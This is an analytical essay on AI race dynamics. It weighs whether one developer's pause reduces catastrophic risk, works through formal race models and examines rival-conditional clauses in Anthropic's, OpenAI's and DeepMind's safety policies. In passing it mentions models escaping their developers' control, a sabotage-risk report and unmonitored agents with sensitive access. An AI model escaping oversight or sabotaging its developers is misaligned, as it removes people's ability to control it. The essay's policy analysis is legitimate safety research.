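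Let W be the value of the outcome for the world, c the amount by which the careful developer holds back (in months of pause, say), and r how hard its rivals race. The rivals may react to the pause, so r depends on c. The effect of a little more restraint is then

dW/dc = Wc + Wr × r′(c).

Wc is the direct effect of the restraint if the rivals carry on exactly as before. r′(c) is the change in the rivals' racing that the restraint causes, and Wr is the effect of a little more racing on the outcome. If racing is dangerous, Wr is negative.

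Suppose a month's pause directly lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.4 percentage points, and the chance rises by 0.1 points for every 1% that rivals speed up. If they respond by going 2% faster, the pause still lowers the risk by 0.2 points overall. If they go 6% faster, the pause raises the risk by 0.2 points.

A pause can also do harm when rivals don't react at all (r′(c) = 0). In that case Wc itself is negative, because a riskier developer comes first. A country's carbon cut can't do harm in this way, since emissions fall if it burns less and nobody else changes anything. In AI, the value of one developer's restraint depends on what the others are doing, so their choices are not separable.

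These possibilities require different evidence. Someone who thinks rivals would race harder has to show how those rivals respond to restraint. A developer that says its rivals will carry on regardless assumes they don't respond, so it has to show that they are likely to win and that their systems would be worse.

### Handing the race to someone worse

Imagine that the careful developer has a 40% chance of being the first to build a system powerful enough to cause a disaster, and a 10% chance of causing one if it is first. Its rivals have the other 60% between them, and their chance of causing a disaster is 30%. The total risk is

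0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 4% + 18% = 22%.

If the developer pauses so long that a rival is certain to be first, the risk rises to 30%, even though no rival has changed its behavior. Such a pause lowers the risk only if it brings the rivals' chance of disaster below 22%, perhaps because they feel less hurried or adopt safety methods that the developer finds while it waits.

A shorter pause might lower the developer's chance of being first by only 10 points. If nothing else changes, the total risk is 24%. If the extra safety research halves the developer's own risk to 5%, the total is 22.5%, still slightly worse than not pausing. But if publishing the results also lowers the rivals' risk by one point, to 29%, the total falls to 21.8%. The rivals now have a 70% chance of being first, so lowering their risk by a point reduces the total more than twice as much as lowering the developer's by a point.

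So far somebody always wins, which means that rivals take over the whole of whatever chance the developer gives up. A pause could instead leave some of that chance unclaimed, because nobody builds the system during the period in question. Let L be the leakage rate, here the share of the developer's 40% that passes to its rivals when it stops. The risk after the pause is

18% + L × 0.4 × 30% = 18% + 12% × L.

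This is below the original 22% only if L is less than one third, because stopping removes 4 percentage points of risk and rivals would add 12 by taking the developer's place. In general, the threshold is the developer's own risk divided by its rivals' risk. It would be two thirds if the rivals' risk were 15%, and 100% if all the developers were equally careful. The threshold for carbon is 100% because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm anywhere. Leakage of 40% would leave most of a carbon cut intact, but it is enough to make this pause harmful.

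The result depends heavily on how careful the developer is. If the developer believes its own risk is 10% but the true figure is 25%, the threshold is five sixths, not one third, and it may reject a pause that would have helped. It may also misjudge its rivals, whose internal safety work it can't see.

### What moves to rivals and what stops moving

Capability leakage occurs when one developer holds back and AI development, talent, money or customers move to its rivals. Chips are the closest parallel to oil. Manufacturers can't expand production quickly, so in the short run another developer will probably buy whatever chips one developer doesn't. The paused company can prevent much of this leakage by keeping its chips to serve customers or do safety research. It has less control over its staff, who can resign, or its investors, who will ask where it will be in two years. Customers may take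 longer to leave, since a company that stops training can still sell its existing models.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) raises several of these worries about pauses that governments impose, probably in only some countries. Belrose expects the least safety-conscious researchers to go to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, some of them remotely, and expects other governments to invest heavily in the hope of taking the lead. If a single company paused, its staff could leave even more easily, because they would only have to change employers. But if the least cautious people left, the company would be more careful when it resumed, and its rivals would become less careful.

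Belrose's main objection is that a pause would hamper safety research. Researchers need to test their methods on capable models, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks the mostly theoretical work of those years achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. A pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than those they had when it began, which in 2023 meant GPT-4.

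*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues nearly the opposite. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, which leaves less time for safety research on models of that level before stronger ones arrive. The two arguments are compatible because safety researchers benefit both from stronger models and from more time with each one. A company that stops after training a very capable model can have both for a while, but if its rivals carry on, its research will gradually become less relevant to the most dangerous systems.

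The company could also move computing power from capabilities research to safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leading country and a follower, in which a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety. A paused laboratory that moved the entire 50% to safety would have 11 times as much computing power for it but would learn only about 2.2 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own and that the other half has diminishing returns. The faster learning would still be valuable, since in the model a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. But it would protect the world from rivals' systems only if the rivals used what the company learned.

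Belrose's list leaves out one possible benefit of a unilateral pause, which is that it would slow development everywhere. The executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, has said, speaking personally, that a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause for this reason. If the United States stopped, its competitors would no longer have American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to find the same ideas themselves. A pause by a single company could likewise slow rivals that copy its methods or train their models on its models' answers.

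This effect is real, but it doesn't by itself show that the pause is worthwhile. The followers still gain on a leader that has stopped, even if more slowly. The world also gets the extra time early, when models are weaker, and may have less room for caution later, when several developers are equally advanced and their models are more dangerous.

A pause may also change how hurried the rivals feel. If they were racing mainly because they feared the careful developer, they can relax when it stops, and a rival with a commanding lead would have more time for safety than anyone had before. They might instead speed up to take advantage of the pause. The table adds up the channels, using invented numbers, for a careful developer that gives up 100 units of capabilities research.

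| Channel | Change in rivals' research |
|---|---|
| Rivals hire its staff and buy its chips | +30 |
| Its customers and investors move to rivals | +15 |
| Rivals have less to copy | −15 |
| Rivals feel less hurried | −10 |
| Total | +20 |

The leakage rate is 20%, below the threshold of one third, so this pause lowers the risk. If the rivals had never copied the developer, the rate would be 35% and the pause would raise the risk slightly. Estimates based only on the first two rows will therefore be too pessimistic, and those based only on the last two will be too optimistic.

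### How long a lead lasts

In Gan's model, a follower catches up with a paused leader partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. After a year, diffusion alone would still leave 28% of the original gap, so the follower needs its own research to catch up fully.

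In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of diffusion to fit them. With that choice, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from diffusion. None of these figures is a measurement. If the follower does more original research than the model assumes, it catches up sooner.

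Gan also shows that the 12-month figure is fragile. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A leader that slows down without stopping can also lose its lead if it progresses more slowly than the follower would through its own research and doesn't finish first.

Most companies at the frontier don't lead every rival by six months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and eight days later the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on an index that combines many tests. Companies that publish their models' weights are further behind. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight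 models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons depend on when companies choose to release their models, so the gaps between the models they use internally could be larger or smaller.

A company with an equally advanced rival can't expect to stop for a year and still be in front. Its pause also wouldn't do much to slow imitation, because the rival has little left to copy and slower companies can copy the rival instead. But if one of the two stops, the other will probably build a dangerous system at about the time one of them would have anyway. The pause then matters mainly because it changes who is first, and it does serious harm only if the remaining company is much more dangerous than the one that paused.

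Companies have sometimes held back finished models, which gives some idea of how quickly others can match them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Two computer science graduates published a copy of about the same size that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March.

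In both cases others had something comparable within about six months, but that doesn't show that holding the models back made things worse. Others could copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had described how it worked, not because staff or money had moved elsewhere, and ChatGPT would probably have appeared whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the commercial race might have started a few months sooner. Neither company stopped its research, so these cases are better evidence about delaying a product than about pausing development.

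### Fewer racers, less hurry

Mathematical models of races show which assumptions make a pause helpful or harmful, though they can't predict what a particular rival will do. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes that several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

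A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ is the highest possible capability, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. Safety is lower when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and higher when capability matters more relative to risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. The table applies their formulas to teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2.

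| Number of teams | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this example, the risk of disaster falls whenever a team drops out, because the others are under less pressure to cut corners. This effect could be large enough to reverse the earlier result, in which a pause that let rivals win every time raised the risk from 22% to 30%. If one of four teams dropped out and the rivals' risk fell in the same proportion as in the first column, it would fall from 30% to 20%, and the pause would reduce the overall risk. In the other two columns the fall is smaller, and the rivals' risk would be 25% or 26%, which is still higher than the 22% without a pause.

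The model assumes that all the teams share the same values and would act the same way in the same position, so no team is inherently more careful than the others. It therefore includes the benefit of having one fewer competitor but not the harm of losing the most careful one. Having fewer competitors doesn't always help, either. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, having more teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then likely to be capable enough not to need shortcuts.

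### When a rival catches up

A pause may change how far ahead the leader is without removing anyone from the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this case for two states competing over a dangerous technology. It assumes that both states learn more about the technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

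If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has poor technology, the lagging state doesn't gamble on deploying too early until it catches up. A pause that lets it catch up therefore raises the risk. But a very hostile state that is behind and has fairly effective technology may deploy too early because it sees no other way to win. Once it catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better, so the risk falls. A leader therefore can't assume that staying ahead of a hostile rival makes the world safer.

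In the same model, sharing safety research can raise the total risk. If a technology is so dangerous that nobody is willing to deploy its most powerful version, making that version somewhat safer may lead both states to use it. The risk doesn't rise in this way when they are already deploying that version. A careful developer that hopes to make up for its pause by publishing its safety research should therefore ask whether the results will make its rivals' existing plans safer or encourage bolder ones.

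Stafford and colleagues caution against treating the model as advice to widen or narrow a gap. They suggest that reducing hostility between rivals, or dissuading both from deploying the technology, may be more effective.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents the bleakest of these models. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do. Whoever deploys it first takes nearly the whole prize. Waiting gives more time for safety research, but each player expects that if it waits, the other will deploy.

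Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying the system, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D.

Each player wants to be first if the upper payoff exceeds the lower one. Both players lose the same amount in a catastrophe, so that loss cancels out, and deploying looks better than waiting whenever V is more than I/π. But being first is profitable only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where the players deploy the system even though each expects to lose by it.

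For example, if the cost of deployment is 4, the chance of safety is 80% and the cost of catastrophe is 100, the players race whenever the prize is worth more than 5, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 30. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the second threshold to 55 but leaves the first at 5, so the players are just as likely to race even though deployment is worthwhile in fewer cases.

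The cancellation assumes that if the first player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system, so the leakage rate is 100%. This may explain why a company or country keeps racing, but it doesn't show that the world gains when it does. If the other player might wait when the first one does, the risk no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

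*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although its model likewise treats losing control of AI as a harm to everyone. Each country chooses between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning safely, so a country may prefer the pause out of self-interest alone.

Tan then lets each player believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. This gives it a further reason to be first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

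D × (π_self − π_rival).

With the risks from the earlier example, the developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe costs 100, the saviour premium is 20. Deployment costs 4, so the developer would want to be first even if the system earned it nothing. The premium rises with the cost of a catastrophe, so a developer that expects a worse catastrophe has a stronger incentive to deploy first.

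If the developer is right that its system is safer, this reasoning is sound but incomplete. Both developers can believe this about their own systems, and at least one must then be wrong. If each system actually has an 80% chance of being safe, neither developer protects anyone by beating the other, and hurrying to do so leaves both with less time to make their systems safer.

### When the leader can afford to stop

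In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about their own profits would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each company can move at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more advanced company has gone beyond what that research can make safe, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

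If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they hold back, and in between they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose that safety advances at half of the maximum speed, and that each company's profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced. If they start level at the limit of what is safe, both are better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever when racing carries a risk equivalent to at least 5% a year. (They may race even so, if each expects the other to.)

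In this model, when one company is ahead, holding back includes a kind of lone pause. The follower goes at full speed, while the leader advances a certain distance beyond what is safe and then stops until either safety research or the follower catches up. The pause does no harm until the follower catches up, because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. Pausing is also in the leader's interest, since it would lose its own profits in a disaster.

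Real followers can be dangerous before they catch up, especially if they are much less careful. The leader also has to know how far along they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint was harder to sustain when companies could hide their progress for a time, because a company could build a larger lead before its rival noticed.

The second-best argument applies only to some kinds of AI race. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, summarizes simulations in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work and the more successful strategies spread. When a disaster is likely enough, developers choose safe work without any outside pressure. When a disaster is unlikely and speed brings large benefits, unsafe work is better for everyone. The region between these is the only one where competitors cut corners even though all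 of them would be better off if nobody did. A careful developer that thinks its rivals force it to race is assuming that it is in this middle region.

### Pausing early or late

The timing of a pause can change its effect even when there are no rivals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers one laboratory as its models become more capable and its stock of computing power grows. Keeping a model in use carries some danger every month, and more for stronger models. The study measures risk as exposure, the sum of this danger over time.

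In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start increases the laboratory's exposure by 0.028 during the pause and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The early model is fairly harmless, and the laboratory resumes with more computing power, so it spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. If the laboratory pauses later, it waits with a more dangerous model. The increase and the reduction are equal for a pause that begins after 12.8 months, and any later pause raises the risk.

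Rivals give a developer another reason not to delay restraint until late in development. In Gan's simulations, a government can limit the risk its developers may run each month, or make them wait before using a new model for research. When the follower keeps racing, either rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader but raises the world's total risk. Both rules slow the leader most toward the end, so the follower can catch up when the systems are most capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the second rule, and it too might reduce the risk from Anthropic's models without reducing the total.

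The benefit of an early pause comes from moving faster afterwards, which Belrose considers a danger. If chips keep improving while nobody may use them to train stronger models, developers can make a sudden jump when the pause ends, a problem the essay calls a hardware overhang. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years but only about a third greater after one. Gan assumes that the total amount of computing power doubles every six months, so it would quadruple during a one-year pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also depends on the assumption that going twice as fast creates no more than twice as much danger per month. If the danger grows faster than that, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit of having waited.

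*Pause For Thought*, an essay about the debate over pausing AI, presents two worries. One is that replacing gradual progress with a sudden jump leaves less opportunity to find mistakes in simpler systems. The other is that if America pauses but China doesn't, America will be where it was before, except that China will have caught up.

A pause can't fully cause both problems, rivals overtaking the developer that stops and a sudden leap in AI when work resumes. If the rivals carry on, they use new chips as they arrive, so the careful developer only moves up to a level others have already reached when it resumes, and the most advanced AI in the world doesn't leap forward. If everyone stops, nobody is overtaken, but all of them may have a large stock of unused computing power, or overhang, when they start again. The overhang is therefore mainly an objection to a general pause that ends abruptly.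 A company that has paused alone can still cause trouble by catching up in a hurry, because its staff will have little time to test each new model before they train the next.

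## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A company that thinks a lone pause might do harm could promise in its safety policy to pause unless its rivals' conduct makes a pause pointless, or to pause only if its rivals are careful too. Anthropic took the first approach in 2023 and moved to something close to the second in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also put clauses about rivals into their policies.

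### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central promise that Anthropic would pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

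Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an exception for rivals. Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It said it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

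Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause and describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to put safeguards in place and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do, whereas the 2024 clause applied only if a particular rival was at or near a threshold.

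Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. Anthropic often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had arrived before the studies finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

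Only some of these are second-best reasons. A company with no rivals would still have trouble interpreting its tests and still couldn't meet an impossible security standard. But it could wait until its tests and security improved, as the 2023 promise required.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations roughly describe what it considers ideal restraint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this separation.

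Anthropic's commitments for itself and its recommendations for the industry are nearly the same for AI that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its present safeguards and expects them to meet the industry standard. The two lists differ for AI that can automate AI research. Under the recommendations, every developer should at that point have a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through state-backed hackers, its own chief executive or the models themselves. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, assess its models' behavior and publish what it finds. These are promises to do work rather than to reach a level of safety, so Anthropic could keep them all and still run a risk that it thinks no developer should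 run.

Appendix A of the policy contains further promises for three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
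| General upleveling | A competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore do a large share of the research before either promise applied.

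Anthropic made another clarification in April, in version 3.1, saying that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate and always had been. The policy now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and it would be free to pause without any policy. But the new wording makes clear that careless rivals don't oblige Anthropic to carry on. The policy adopts only the mildest conclusion of the second-best argument, that a company need not pause alone. When Amodei put off pretraining in November, he cited security and alignment, neither of which is a trigger in Appendix A.

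### When a developer can't tell what its rivals are doing

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors' safeguards were weak. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors' safeguards are strong or if it has a clear lead. The table leaves out this last case.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
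|---|---|---|
| Their safeguards are strong | Keep strong safeguards | Match or exceed theirs |
| Their safeguards are weak | May lower its own | Carry out its own plan |
| It can't tell | Keep strong safeguards | Carry out its own plan |

The two versions differ most in the last row, and Anthropic says in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A rival's secrecy left Anthropic's duties in place under version 2, but under version 3 it prevents the stricter duties from taking effect. This gives a careful rival a reason to open itself to inspection, since it can bind Anthropic to the stricter duties by proving that its own safeguards are good. But the proof has no effect if even one other competitor won't do the same.

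### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rule is closer to Anthropic's earlier one. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax a safeguard after rigorously confirming that another developer had built or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

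Google DeepMind used looser language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant company adopted them. DeepMind's own decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

That is an argument that acting alone would be useless, not harmful. OpenAI's clause requires the strongest evidence of the three, because a forecast that someone will be careless isn't enough to trigger it.

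### How much risk does one more system add?

If the industry's AI poses a high risk, Anthropic may still go ahead based on a marginal risk analysis, which it defines as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also disclose any significant absolute risk from its models, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' systems.

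How much risk another unguarded model adds depends on the danger. If a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second unguarded model adds little risk, because the two are substitutes and the terrorist needs only one. Another model adds more risk when it is a new source of danger. If each company's most advanced model has an independent 5% chance of escaping the company's control and causing a catastrophe, one such model poses a risk of 5%, two pose almost 10%, and four pose about 19%.

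A rival's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for relaxing a filter on questions about biology than for training a model that the company may not be able to control. It excuses relaxing the filter only while the rival's model is as capable, as easy to use and as poorly protected as the company's own would be without it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, imagining a scenario in which others went ahead and Anthropic wasn't "contributing any additional risk". But if the main worry is losing control of AI, a developer at the frontier will usually add to the risk.

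### How a marginal standard can sink

A marginal standard also lets risk compound when every company uses it. Suppose that four developers take turns releasing new systems, and each releases one only if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. If the risk starts at 1% and each system adds the full tenth, the risk rises to about 1.5% once all four have released a system. It reaches 6.7% after five rounds and 45% after ten, though every release complied with the rule. A fixed ceiling of 2% would have prevented the eighth release.

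The baseline rises because each company counts its rivals' systems as background, including those the rivals justified by pointing to that company's own. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition obscures this, because a rival's system that is unavoidable today may exist only because the rival applied the same reasoning a year ago.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the developer it cites stops two companies that both follow it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The more careful company can drop to just above the other's level, but the less careful one can't then cite it to go lower. Both can still lower their safeguards by citing a third company that follows no such rule. If the third company's safeguards score 50 out of 100, each of the others could drop from 90 to 51. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully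 increase, might prevent this, but only if someone counts all the reductions together. Judged separately, each reduction might make no meaningful difference, just as each of Glover's hundred bandits could truthfully say of taking one more bean.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. In his second essay, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

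This is plausible for inexpensive practices that applicants and customers can see, though the evidence is Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in. A long pause is visible too, but it would cost a company far more than a practice that helps it recruit.

### Would Appendix A stop the slide?

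The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead sets a minimum standard, because Anthropic would have to contain the risk whatever its rivals' standards were. But the promise lasts only as long as the lead, and it requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence when a rival is as close behind as OpenAI was in November.

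Anthropic's promise about competitors with strong safety measures binds it only if all relevant competitors have them. Suppose Anthropic has three such competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety. If these chances are independent, there is a 51% chance that all three can make one, and with five competitors the chance falls to 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, so the promise would bind it less often than these figures suggest.

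General upleveling is better at preventing standards from declining, because a single competitor with stronger safety measures is enough to trigger it. It could gradually raise standards if companies took turns introducing improvements. However, it covers only measures that another company has already adopted and that Anthropic can match at a similar cost.

If every developer adopted Appendix A when all of them already had strong safeguards and could prove it, each would have to stay at least level with the others, and the arrangement might last. If all of them had weak safeguards and none had a clear lead, nobody would be bound to improve or delay, because each would be waiting for evidence that the others had already become careful. A promise to match competitors can therefore help maintain strong safeguards, but it can't easily bring them about. To do that, companies would need to promise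 to start together, for example on a date when inspectors confirmed that all of them were ready.

When Anthropic has close rivals and only some of them are careful, Appendix A requires no delay. This is also the situation in the second-best argument. Anthropic still has its own plan, its duty to publish risks and its freedom to pause, but it judges for itself how much to hold back.

### Which safeguards can rivals' conduct excuse?

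The second-best argument applies most clearly to training new models, because a company that stops gives up part of its lead. Whether this makes the world less safe is a separate question. Many other safeguards require little sacrifice, and rivals' carelessness is no reason to omit them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Version 3.0 of the company's policy requires the board's approval only when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision.

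Making security depend on what rivals do is harder to justify. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to a standard that would protect model weights against theft by states, and instead recommends it for the industry. But good security is no less valuable when rivals are careless. If the danger is that a less careful developer will take the lead, stealing Anthropic's best model would help it do so. Anthropic's recommendations also imply that companies under a credible safety regime wouldn't have to guard their weights against one another, so more security is needed when only some companies comply.

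The best reason for not promising strict security is that it is expensive and slows researchers down. Suppose it slowed research by a tenth for a year, setting the company back about 1.2 months. If it also prevented a 20% chance of a theft that would wipe out a six-month lead, it would save 1.2 months on average, so the company would lose no lead overall. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason for weaker security should be able to make this comparison. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't think Anthropic should slow down merely because it can't prevent the theft of its weights, even once its models can dramatically accelerate AI research.

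Anthropic also gave up one promise that had little to do with theft or speed. Under its earlier policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model having dangerous goals. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and only recommends that the industry make such an argument. Writing an affirmative case takes time, but its value to the public hardly depends on whether rivals write theirs. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which may include some of what the affirmative case would have contained.

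### Who decides that a condition is met

Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead, whether its competitors' safeguards are strong and whether a model is highly capable. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds close to the doubling of progress that would make a model highly capable, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

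Anthropic's record shows how difficult these judgments are. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this capability out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the assessment led to the change, and Anthropic's staff had been discussing a policy of this kind since at least January 2025. But any company that writes its own conditions can change them as it gets close to meeting them.

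Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review. Such a review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticize a decision but can't block it.

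The reports do contain some unwelcome news. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August edition, covers a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, as well as the edition's section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier.

Reviewers who see only Anthropic's documents still can't check the claims that matter most for the second-best argument, because those claims are about other companies. Anthropic promises only its best efforts to assess its competitors' safeguards. An evaluator with staff inside several companies could compare them directly. Besides checking Anthropic's own claims, the embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed could therefore supply the evidence about competitors without which Appendix A may never apply.

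### The dispute over the change

Much of the argument over version 3.0 is about whether Anthropic broke its word. The policy had always been open to revision and contained an exception for rivals. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit this in advance, and that others are still right to hold it to account. Habryka agrees on both points. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have promised to follow it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of that promise.

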